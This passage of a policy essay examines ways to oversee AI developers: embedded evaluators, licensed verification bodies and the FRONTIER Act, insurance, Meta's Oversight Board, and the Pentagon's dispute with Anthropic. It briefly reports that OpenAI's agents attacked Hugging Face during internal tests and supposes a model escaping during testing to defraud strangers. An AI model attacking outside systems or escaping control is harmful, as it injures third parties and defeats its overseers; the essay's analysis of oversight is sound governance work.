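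Using several evaluators could provide a second measurement, like the one that exposed false reports in Gujarat. At OpenAI, both METR and Apollo will look for misbehaviour during training, so a lenient report from one might stand out against the other's. But OpenAI chose all four organisations and will decide which to invite back. If evaluators compete for access, the company can favour the most lenient. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, and a test that another team can repeat is harder to fake.

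Anthropic has brought in SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture alongside METR. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. METR has only about 35 employees, and a firm of Accenture's size could solve that staffing problem. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a financial interest in those businesses trusting the models. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

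### Little power to misuse

Embedded evaluators acting alone can do little harm. They can publish an unfair report or leak a secret, but they can't direct a model or delay its release. The company keeps its power and therefore its incentive to take risks, which evaluators reduce only by making misconduct more likely to be exposed. The evaluators' rewards, if any, are access, reputation and the prospect of better jobs.

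The company can remove the evaluators, and it can train and release models without their agreement. OpenAI also approves each person Transluce sends. A developer that removed its evaluators would have to explain why, and the embarrassment might deter one that markets itself as careful, but probably not one with something worse to hide. A draft bill in Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and the companies could not dismiss them.

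Gyges fears that METR's presence will give the appearance of oversight and undermine real regulation, the same use Olney saw for the railroad commission. The early evidence suggests otherwise, since METR's first report from inside Anthropic led to stronger demands for government action. But a series of reassuring reports with most of the evidence redacted could weaken those demands.

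## Private verifiers licensed by the state

METR and the other embedded evaluators work inside AI companies only because the companies let them in. Some scholars and lawmakers want outside assessors to hold a state licence instead. In the usual version, the government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to judge whether developers meet it. The IVOs compete for business from the developers, who pay them.

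### Regulatory markets and private governance

The idea goes back to a 2019 draft by Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The published version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), starts from two weaknesses in existing regulation. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements for AI. Industry bodies can write the requirements, but then people who aren't accountable to voters decide how much risk is acceptable.

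Hadfield and Clark propose that government set the outcome, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and require companies to buy the services of a licensed private regulator. The regulator could choose its own methods, and government would audit its results. They hope competition will produce new tools that they think the public sector is unlikely to build, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions.

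Licensing private regulators suits harms that a government can count. Car accidents happen often enough for a government to judge whether a private regulator is doing its job, but the aim is to have no AI catastrophes, so somebody has to estimate the risk. If a private regulator makes that estimate, it also makes much of the value judgement that Hadfield and Clark wanted to leave to voters.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on their work but makes participation voluntary. A government commission would license the private bodies, which would publish their own safety standards and audit their clients once a year. Dean Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that has since turned the proposal into model legislation.

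Ball distrusts a single government regulator partly because AI companies might capture it. AI also threatens the work of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and a central regulator would give them all one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check an AI system's output. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

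He also doubts that a government agency would have the money or technology for the job. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips, has had outdated computers and too little funding, even though both parties often support the controls. Developers might also refuse to share sensitive information with a regulator that could use it against them.

These are good reasons to expect trouble from a central regulator, but they also apply to Ball's scheme. It still needs a public commission that can license or close any private body, and interest groups could lobby that commission. Ball would make the commission less attractive to lobby by letting it judge applicants' technical ability and investigate negligence, but not write broad rules. Funding is a harder problem, because if Congress would underfund an agency that inspects AI companies, it might also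 underfund the commission.

### A shield in exchange for inspection

Developers would join Ball's scheme for protection from tort claims, which are lawsuits by injured people seeking compensation. Nobody could sue a certified developer over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The developer would still be liable for its own use of the models, for example if one escaped during testing and defrauded strangers. It would also lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

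Ball defends the shield by comparing AI developers to phone companies, which victims of telephone fraud can't sue. He argues that human-level AI would have so many uses that a developer could be liable for almost anything its customers did, and that juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards one case at a time. But the comparison is imperfect, because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can also monitor how customers use it. Ball himself lists such monitoring among the safeguards that only developers can provide.

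The shield protects a certified developer from almost all liability, so the public depends on the verifier to check the developer's safety precautions. Ball offers two milder versions that would leave the developer with more to lose. The protection could stop above a limit, such as $500 million in damage, or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise.

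In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht supports Ball's general approach but thinks developers might leave the scheme when it mattered most. A company that believed it was about to release a world-changing system might not care what a court would decide years later. Leicht also worries that government would lose the skills to intervene in such a case if private bodies did the everyday oversight. Because companies join the scheme out of fear of lawsuits, liability law would have to stay as harsh as Ball says it is.

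### From a Californian bill to a federal one

California's SB 813 came closest to Ball's design. It would have given developers protection from tort liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed this session, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut enacted a more cautious pilot in the spring of 2026, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

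The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill introduced in July, is much more detailed and would make verification compulsory for the biggest developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* page still listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

| | Who licenses the verifiers | Why a developer would take part |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 (failed) | The state attorney general | A shield from tort liability |
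| Connecticut's pilot (enacted) | The consumer-protection department, which may approve up to five | Certification helps in court but is not a complete shield |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (pending) | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department | Fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation |

Under the July text, a "very large" developer must hire an IVO to assess whether its safety policies and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The IVO can see unredacted records and question staff. At least every six months, it sends a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer can't keep unfavorable findings from the government. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has seven more days to judge whether the fixes are adequate. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must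 alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

A separate auditor checks whether the developer follows its published safety policies. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner piece by a Fathom author, contrasts that kind of audit with independent verification, which it describes as a crash test of the products themselves. The bill's July text is less ambitious. Its IVOs assess the company's policies, monitoring and safeguards, and may test models as part of this, but the bill does not specify any test that a model must pass.

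The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball has also been a fellow, approves of this flexibility because methods will change faster than statutes. But the flexibility also makes the standard vague. Under the bill, a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Two honest verifiers could disagree widely about that, so it would be hard to tell whether a verifier was being lenient or was just optimistic.

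By early December, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's original sponsors, had proposed a revised version with no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. The July text's terms for verifiers may therefore not be final. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new auditing and verification duties on developers of frontier models, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The revised bill would not override stronger state laws, so a state could require a stricter verifier than the federal government does.

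### When the developer picks its judge

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents the IVO model as a separation of builder, verifier and standard-setter. But the builder usually chooses and pays the verifier. The central objection in the AI Frontiers essay is that the verifier's financial interests may therefore conflict with high safety standards. Competition is supposed to reward the verifier with the best methods, but it could equally reward the one that makes the fewest demands on builders.

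Credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are the obvious precedent. Banks that bundled mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. A bank could seek preliminary opinions from several agencies and hire the most generous. The agencies gave top ratings to large numbers of securities backed by risky American mortgages, then downgraded many of them when house prices fell. Investors had relied on those ratings, and regulators had used them in banking rules.

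Fees were only one cause, since the agencies also relied on statistical models that underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Companies had paid for ratings of their ordinary bonds for decades without a comparable disaster. The practice seems to have done the most damage where the product was new and complicated and a few large clients supplied much of the work, all of which would be true of AI verification.

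AI verifiers differ from rating agencies in other ways. The July bill sends the verifier's findings straight to the government, so a developer could not collect several verdicts and use the most lenient, though it could still hire a verifier known for leniency. American regulators had little legal power over the rating agencies until shortly before the crash, whereas an IVO would need a licence from the start. But ordinary bonds default often enough for investors to check an agency's ratings against what happened later, while AI verifiers may have no such record until it is too late to prevent serious harm.

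The bill requires an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry, but the IVO's income would come from that industry. A developer may not tie its compliance auditor's pay to the audit's result, but the section on IVOs contains no such ban. Nor does that section prohibit replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one. The under secretary could add both rules by regulation. The bill also requires a yearly report to Congress on the verifiers' independence, which might expose a decline in standards but would not prevent it.

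### Paying verifiers to be vigilant

Verifiers can also fail through laziness. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how a government could pay private regulators to make an effort. In the model, each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. AI companies see that choice and then decide how safely to work. Some companies are always safe, some never are, and some are safe only if their regulator is careful. Over time, regulators and companies copy their most successful peers.

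The paper compares two kinds of government payment. A bounty rewards a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. A vigilant incentive goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any regulator that misses unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

In their main example, careful work costs a regulator 1 unit more than lax work, and the government payment is 1.2. A careful regulator catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, and a lax one never does. The regulators' profits are then:

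| What companies do | Bounty: careful | Bounty: lax | Vigilant: careful | Vigilant: lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row explains the result. Companies that respond to scrutiny behave well under a careful regulator, so the regulator catches nobody and earns no bounty, however large the bounty is. It loses its whole investment and learns to be lax, and the companies go back to taking risks. With the vigilant incentive, the careful regulator keeps 1.2 and spends 1, for a gain of 0.2, while the lax one has to return its payment.

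Safety improves only when careful regulation changes what companies do. That requires a high enough chance of detection and a payment that covers the extra cost of careful work. The gains come in the "dilemma zone", where companies profit from cutting corners but society would be better off if they didn't. Outside that zone, the scheme can slow down development that was already safe enough. The improvement is also incomplete. When companies are always safe, a lax regulator earns more than a careful one (top row), so some regulators relax and unsafe behaviour returns.

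The model leaves out the most worrying part of the IVO proposals. It assigns companies to regulators, so a company can't look for a lenient one. It also excludes capture and collusion, because a regulator chooses only how much effort to make and can't take a bribe or soften a finding to please a client. If a reputation for leniency brought in extra business worth more than 0.2, a lax regulator would earn more than a careful one in the bottom row as well, and the vigilant incentive would fail.

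The model also assumes that the government always discovers what a lax regulator missed. If it discovered only some failures, the regulator's expected loss would have to exceed the cost of careful work. With a payment of 1.2, the government would need to catch at least five failures in six. A government that could do that would already know a great deal about AI companies. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme requires the government to monitor the market closely.

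### Assignment by somebody else

The Gujarat trial suggests that having a third party assign the verifier is one remedy for shopping around, because a developer could no longer reward leniency with repeat business. But the case for private verifiers rests on competition, and if clients were assigned at random, a verifier with better or cheaper methods would not win more of them.

The government could send more work to the verifiers that performed best, but an official would have to score them. That official could give low scores to a verifier that was strict with a favoured company, leaving it with little work. Assigning work by lottery is harder to abuse, but it needs a reasonable number of verifiers, and Connecticut will have at most five. Leicht points out that if government also requires verifiers to protect developers' secrets to a high standard, the cost may keep new verifiers out.

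The July bill contains a partial substitute, an extra assessment that the under secretary can order at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. If a different IVO did this assessment without knowing the original conclusion, it would resemble the unannounced re-checks in Gujarat, though it would be a weaker test of the judgement that a model's benefits outweighed its risks.

### A licence to lose

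Fathom instead answers the worry about leniency by pointing out that the government can revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". This resembles the vigilant incentive, since the verifier keeps something valuable unless the government finds that it missed a problem. Under the July text, the under secretary must revoke the licence if models an IVO has verified turn out not to meet the safety standard, which could happen before any disaster. Outdated methods are also grounds for revocation, which gives verifiers a reason to keep improving.

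An IVO can keep its licence after such a failure if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This protects honest verifiers from being punished for a developer's inaction. But it may encourage them to recommend every conceivable fix, so that they can point to the right one later. Developers and officials would then have trouble finding the warnings that mattered.

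The licence matters more because an IVO would have little else to lose. It would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless seriously injured victims, or representatives of those killed or seriously injured, could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The fines in the bill's verification section apply only to developers. Immunity may persuade good firms to enter a risky business, but it could also let a careless verifier keep years of fees after a disaster.

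Under Ball's proposal, if a lenient body certified two developers and one of them caused a major harm, the commission could revoke the body's licence, and both developers would lose their liability shield. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a body known for low standards, but those who had already joined would share a reason to hide its mistakes. The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that covered most of the industry. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument, designed so that the commission revokes licences only for serious misconduct. That leaves little to deter less serious leniency.

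The officials who control the licences could also misuse them. An official who disliked a developer might threaten its verifier, which could protect itself by writing a harsher report. A friendly official might overlook a verifier's failures. In either case, the temptation moves from the verifier to an official with power over the whole market.

### Putting the insurer's money at risk

AI Frontiers proposes replacing these verifiers with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own capital, whereas a verifier paid by the developer keeps its fee even if it is wrong. The insurer therefore has a reason to inspect carefully and charge dangerous companies more.

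Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who founded a nonprofit to promote independent audits, also thinks insurers and investors could help get developers to hire auditors (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). His funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, which both have an interest in how this market develops.

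Insurance works less well for the largest disasters. Suppose a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected cost is $100 million a year. But an insurer with $5 billion in capital goes bankrupt after losing that amount, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year. Its financial incentive to inspect the developer therefore reflects a twentieth of the expected damage, and victims or taxpayers bear the rest. If insurers expect the government to rescue them, they take risks at the public's expense.

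The developer may also become more careless once it is insured, as a driver might. The insurer can make the developer bear part of any loss or require safeguards as a condition of coverage, but it would have to understand AI systems to set those terms well. Insurers also compete for customers, and one that charges too little for the risk of a rare catastrophe may win business and look successful for many years.

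Insurance can't simply be added to Ball's proposal, because an insurer pays only when its client is liable, and Ball would remove much of that liability. He also notes that in the 1980s, uncertainty about lawsuits made insurance hard to afford or even find for vaccine makers, day-care providers and others. If that happened with AI, compulsory insurance would give insurers the power to stop a developer from operating. A few large insurers might use that power to avoid risk regardless of a model's benefits, or they might give in when a valuable customer threatened to leave.

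Even so, an insurer that could lose a large sum of its own money has a better reason to be strict than a verifier that is paid in fees. Insurance seems to work best for moderate harms that happen often enough to price. For catastrophes, public re-checks of a verifier's work look more promising, since they don't depend on anyone being able to pay for the damage.

### What a verifier could do and who could drop it

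Under the July bill, an IVO could criticise a developer and refer violations to law enforcement, but it couldn't fine anyone or stop a release. Ball's private bodies would have more power because they could withdraw a client's liability shield. The shield could be worth billions to a developer facing a major lawsuit, so a corrupt body might demand favours for leaving it in place.

A verifier stands to win its next contract by being lenient, and its staff may hope for jobs at the companies they assess. Ball suggests limiting the share of staff who come from the AI industry and making them sell their investments in it. Those rules address the staff's past ties to the industry better than their hopes of future jobs there.

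Both the government and the developer can punish a verifier, but the developer can do it much more easily. The under secretary needs grounds to revoke a licence, while under the July text a developer can apparently just hire another verifier. A better rule would let a developer leave its IVO only with the under secretary's consent, or at fixed intervals unrelated to the findings. An IVO would then risk less by writing a harsh report, although the under secretary would gain another decision that companies might try to influence.

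Ball's scheme would let developers refuse certification. The July bill requires companies to hire an IVO if they have both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a well-funded laboratory with few sales would be exempt. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the under secretary can raise that threshold but not lower it. Ball warned that some thresholds of this kind had already missed advanced reasoning models. Companies required to hire an IVO could still release a model against the IVO's advice, unless the government intervened.

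## Meta's Oversight Board as a model for AI companies

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has accepted a firmer check than the July bill's verifiers would provide, though on a much narrower matter. It promises to obey the Oversight Board, a body it created and pays for, on whether individual posts stay up. The board has no power over Meta's AI research or, unlike the overseers at OpenAI and Anthropic, over the company's directors. But in July 2026 two of its members proposed that AI companies set up similar bodies.

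### A court for posts

In 2018, Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor, had the idea that Facebook needed a Supreme Court, according to a Washington Post feature republished by the Sun Journal. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took up the suggestion. The company was then in crisis over a leak of users' personal data and over hate speech on its platform during the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar.

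The board's roughly 20 members come from around the world and serve fixed terms. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own, as a founding member explains in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*.

Users can appeal to the board after exhausting Meta's own appeals process, and Meta can also refer cases. The board chooses which cases to hear. For each standard decision, a panel of five members writes a draft and the whole board votes on it. This is supposed to happen within 90 days, but the board has missed that deadline. It can move faster in emergencies. Members ask whether Meta followed its own rules, and then whether those rules respect international human rights law.

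Meta must follow the board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The board also recommends changes to Meta's rules and how it enforces them, and gives opinions on policy questions. Meta doesn't have to follow this advice, but it must respond to recommendations publicly, within 60 days according to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*.

Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust. It put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back, and the trust can spend it only on the board's work.

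### Rulings and recommendations

The board has issued more than 200 decisions in a little over five years. Kenji Yoshino, a board member and constitutional law professor at New York University, said on the *Scaling Laws* podcast in August 2026 that Meta has obeyed all of them (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026). The board has overturned Meta's decisions on posts from Afghanistan, Haiti and Taiwan, among other places. In September 2026 it told Meta to take down two deepfakes, one of a local politician in Scotland and the other of a Muslim campaigner, and issued nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*).

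The number of reversals does not measure how often Meta gets things wrong, because the board selects cases that it thinks will be revealing. Some reversals are also uncontested, since the board issues "summary" decisions on posts where Meta changed its mind after learning that the board had picked the case.

The best evidence that the board's rulings restrain Meta is a case where obeying might have been expensive. Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with a beating in a speech, and Meta left the video up. Yoshino concedes that Meta's position was arguable, since the threat was one clip in a long recording, but the board found that the speech incited violence and ordered Meta to remove the video. Meta did so, even though board members feared that Hun Sen would respond by throwing Facebook out of Cambodia or shutting down the country's internet.

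Yoshino thinks the recommendations have nevertheless mattered more than the rulings, many of which correct "knuckleheaded" mistakes that Meta would have fixed if anyone there had looked properly. How many recommendations Meta has carried out depends on who is counting:

- The board's five-year review, Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, gives 75 per cent of more than 300. Yoshino's own account of that figure includes recommendations that Meta adopted only in part.
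- In its annual report for 2024, the Oversight Board arrived at 74 per cent of 317 by including work in progress and things Meta said it was already doing.
- Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 80 per cent of 326, but this includes recommendations whose feasibility Meta was still exploring.

Meta's figure is the least informative because a company can "explore" a recommendation for years. The board has tried to measure results itself. After it persuaded Meta to allow an Iranian protest slogan against the country's supreme leader, posts containing the slogan rose by 29 per cent on the Instagram accounts it tracked. Other events in Iran could have contributed to the rise. The board would learn more from Meta's internal data, but Meta does not always provide it, according to Platformer's *Meta's data dance with its Oversight Board*.

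### The overhaul of January 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end fact-checking in the United States, relax its hate speech rules and stop scanning proactively for less serious violations. The new rules allowed users to call gay people mentally ill. Zuckerberg reportedly led the push after meeting Donald Trump, then president-elect. Meta had sometimes asked the board for advice on major policy changes, but it did not consult the board on these, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*.

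The board used its four open cases about hate speech to examine the new rules, but it could not suspend the changes while it did so. In April it publicly rebuked Meta for making the changes hastily and issued 17 recommendations (The Star, *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025).

Zuckerberg had a case for acting. He said the old system made too many mistakes and censored too much, and the board had often complained that Meta removed legitimate political speech. But this was probably the most important decision about speech that Meta had made since the board began work, and the board learned of it too late to influence it.

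An advisory board can at least embarrass a company that ignores it. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, describes how Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Mass resignation is a real threat, but a board can carry it out only once.

### What Yoshino and Lemos want from AI companies

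Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, a Brazilian lawyer, set out their proposal in July. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, argue that legislation is necessary but too slow to be enough. They want AI companies to accept three things:

- overseers from around the world who control their own membership and can make some decisions that bind the company;
- standards that the company can't change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law or a charter it has committed to in advance;
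- published decisions with reasons, and a public response from the company.

They would protect the overseers by making their funding irrevocable and giving them fixed, staggered terms that end early only for cause. They therefore criticise the one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees and the secrecy of the trust's governing agreement, which Anthropic has since published.

Both authors disclose that they sit on the board they recommend. The board has been looking for work with AI companies while its funding from Meta is in doubt, so they have an interest in AI companies adopting the idea. That is a reason to check their account of the board's record against other people's, but it doesn't weaken their argument for longer terms or published reasons.

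### Money that runs out

Meta decides what the board may rule on and how long to fund it. Because the trust is irrevocable, Meta can't punish a ruling by taking back money it has already paid, but it can decline to pay more. In the Gujarat model's terms, the trust protects the overseer's present income, but the company it oversees still controls its future income, R.

Meta has at least threatened to use this power. In 2023 it privately warned that it might reduce its support for the board. In 2026 it told members that it might stop funding the board after 2028, having already cut the budget significantly, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. In May the board's co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would secure the board's operations through 2028. Neither side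 disclosed the amount.

Meta was cutting costs elsewhere to pay for AI, and there is no evidence that it was retaliating for any ruling. The founding member who wrote for Just Security says dependence on Meta has not compromised the board's independence, and the April 2025 rebuke supports that. But members know when the funding ends, and they will be more tempted to go easy on Meta as 2028 approaches.

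The obvious solution is for the board to find other clients, but that also requires Meta's permission. Some AI companies have privately told the board they would be open to working with it, Engadget reports, but by April Meta had not agreed to the necessary changes in the board's legal documents. Meta now competes with those companies, and board members have learned a lot about Meta's internal systems.

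Yoshino says that if the board were starting today, it would not rely on Meta alone for money. He has approached other companies and found that they refuse because they see it as Meta's board, don't want a competitor to get the credit, and can read its published opinions for free. Publishing its reasons makes the board more accountable, but it leaves other companies with little reason to pay.

### Two hundred cases among millions of appeals

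The board has decided a tiny fraction of the millions of appeals it has received. By comparison, Appeals Centre Europe, which the board's trust helped to set up under European law, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed with the platforms in 59 per cent of the cases where it could review the content.

Kate Klonick, a law professor who watched from inside Meta as it created the board, calls the complaint about numbers misguided. Many appeals concern plain errors that Meta is willing to correct, and she has been surprised by how much the board's recommendations achieve.

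A single board case can help correct errors that no appeals body could handle one by one. In a case about a Colombian cartoon depicting police violence, Meta's reviewers had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of banned images, so Meta's software removed every copy that anyone posted. After the board took up the case, Meta built a system to spot images in the bank that produce many successful appeals.

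This answers much of the objection about scale, but only where Meta agrees to make the change. The board can force Meta to act on a single post, but it can only advise Meta on the system that handles billions of posts.

### Does the board shield Meta?

Shortly before the 2024 US election, a critic told Pamela San Martín, a co-chair of the board, that the board was "merely a bit of PR spin", according to PC Gamer's *Meta funded regulator for AI disinformation on Meta's platform comes under fire*. On this view, the board makes Meta look accountable and so weakens the case for regulating it, as Olney hoped the railroad commission would do for the railroads.

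Yoshino had the same worry when he interviewed for the job and says he did not want to be a "heat shield". He now sees no evidence that the board has protected Meta from regulation, and points out that it did not slow the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. He argues that the board should be judged against the alternatives. It sees only a small part of Meta's operations, but nobody else outside the company sees as much.

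The European law is limited evidence, since nobody knows what legislators would have done without the board. The companies that turned the board down provide better support for Yoshino. Many of them said it had failed to improve Meta's image, and a board that doesn't improve a company's image can't shield it much. Meta still tries to get some credit for the board. In its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), it praised an "industry-leading model of independent oversight" in the same year that it cut the board's budget.

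Klonick adds that senior people at Meta who once tried to kill the board have come to like it, because it does difficult thinking for them. They may have learned to value good advice, and they may also have noticed that the board rarely stops them from doing anything they care about.

### Decisions that nobody can reverse

If Meta wrongly removes a post, the board can still restore it three months later, though the user will have lost some readers. An AI developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, can't recall the copies. If it keeps the model on its own servers instead, it can withdraw the model but can't undo an attack that somebody has already carried out with it. Review can't always wait until release either, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests.

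An AI company would therefore have to wait for its board's ruling before acting. Schuett and colleagues call deployment "a decisive moment" and suggest an ethics board might have the power to veto or delay it. The founding member writing for Just Security says a body that only responds to harm is "structurally too slow for AI" and that an oversight body should have the mandate and resources to anticipate risks. Yoshino and Lemos also want accountability before a catastrophe, but they don't say whether their boards would approve training runs or releases.

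Someone would also have to bring the case. When Meta removes a post, the user knows and can appeal. People who might be harmed by an unreleased model don't know that it exists, and many of them will never be the company's customers. The board would therefore have to open cases itself, which requires a right to know what the company is training.

Human rights law would help less, too. It offers tests for deciding whether a restriction on speech is necessary and proportionate, but none for deciding whether a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe is acceptable. The board also couldn't learn from a long series of similar cases, as it did with wrongly banned images. It might have to leave the most important evidence out of its published reasons, because publishing details of how a model could help build a weapon would be dangerous.

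An AI company could also lose far more by obeying an oversight body. Removing Hun Sen's video put one national market at risk for Meta, while holding back a flagship model could cost a developer billions of dollars. Meta's record shows that a company will keep a promise to obey when it usually loses little by doing so. That is weak evidence of what an AI company would do if it had a finished model and a competitor was about to release its own.

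An AI board could also make the company's own staff less careful. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they relied on an ethics board to do it, which would be especially dangerous if the board could only make superficial checks.

The model fits reversible decisions much better. AI companies also ban users, and their chatbots refuse requests and follow published rules about what they may say. A board could hear appeals about these decisions, correct mistakes and recommend better rules, much as Meta's does now. Such a board would be useful, but someone else would have to oversee the largest risks.

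### Little power and one paymaster

On its own, the board can order Meta to restore or remove a post and can criticise the company in public. A biased majority could favour one side in a political dispute, but only one post at a time and with its reasons published. Moving such limited power from Meta to the board creates little new temptation to misuse it.

The members' main reason to be lenient is that Meta controls the board's future funding and whether the board can work for AI companies. Meta can't take back the trust's money to punish a ruling, but it can let the board close. Users, whom the board is meant to protect, have no vote on its members and no way to keep it open. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but is otherwise mostly free to act as it chooses, as it showed in January 2025.

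An AI board with a veto over releases would be a stronger check, but the company would have much more to gain from influencing it. Its funding would need to come from a source the company couldn't cut off. The founding member suggests an industry-wide fund, and Yoshino would also have many companies pay. Other companies have been declining to join Meta's board since 2020, so it would probably take a law to make companies contribute to such a fund.

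## The United States government as customer and overseer of Anthropic

No AI company could let the United States government run out of money, as Meta can with its overseer. The government can also do far more damage to a company than a critical report would. In 2026 it was also one of Anthropic's customers, and it wanted to use Claude without two limits the company had set. When Anthropic refused to drop them, officials labelled the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since ruled on versions of that label, one for Anthropic and one against it.

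### The limits Anthropic kept

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 the terms for the Pentagon were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. For about two years the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

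That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include such a clause in all its AI contracts. His strategy document says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *When the court said Orwellian*.

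On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers whose products someone might sabotage. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, since a government would not normally force a company to supply its military with a product it considered a sabotage risk.

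Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the technology of what he called a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later, Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defence. The formal determination followed on 3 March and relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying he thought they were "very close".

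### Elected officials or a supplier

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute, the think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, makes the argument more calmly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything.

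This argument is serious because nobody elected Amodei, and another supplier might one day forbid the military to defend an ally. The Pentagon also called the limits unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them (Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*). Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If that was true, keeping the limits would have restricted the Pentagon very little, and the dispute was mostly about who gets to set them.

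Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A government might lawfully hold millions of records about its citizens, more than any staff of analysts could read, and a model could read them all. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

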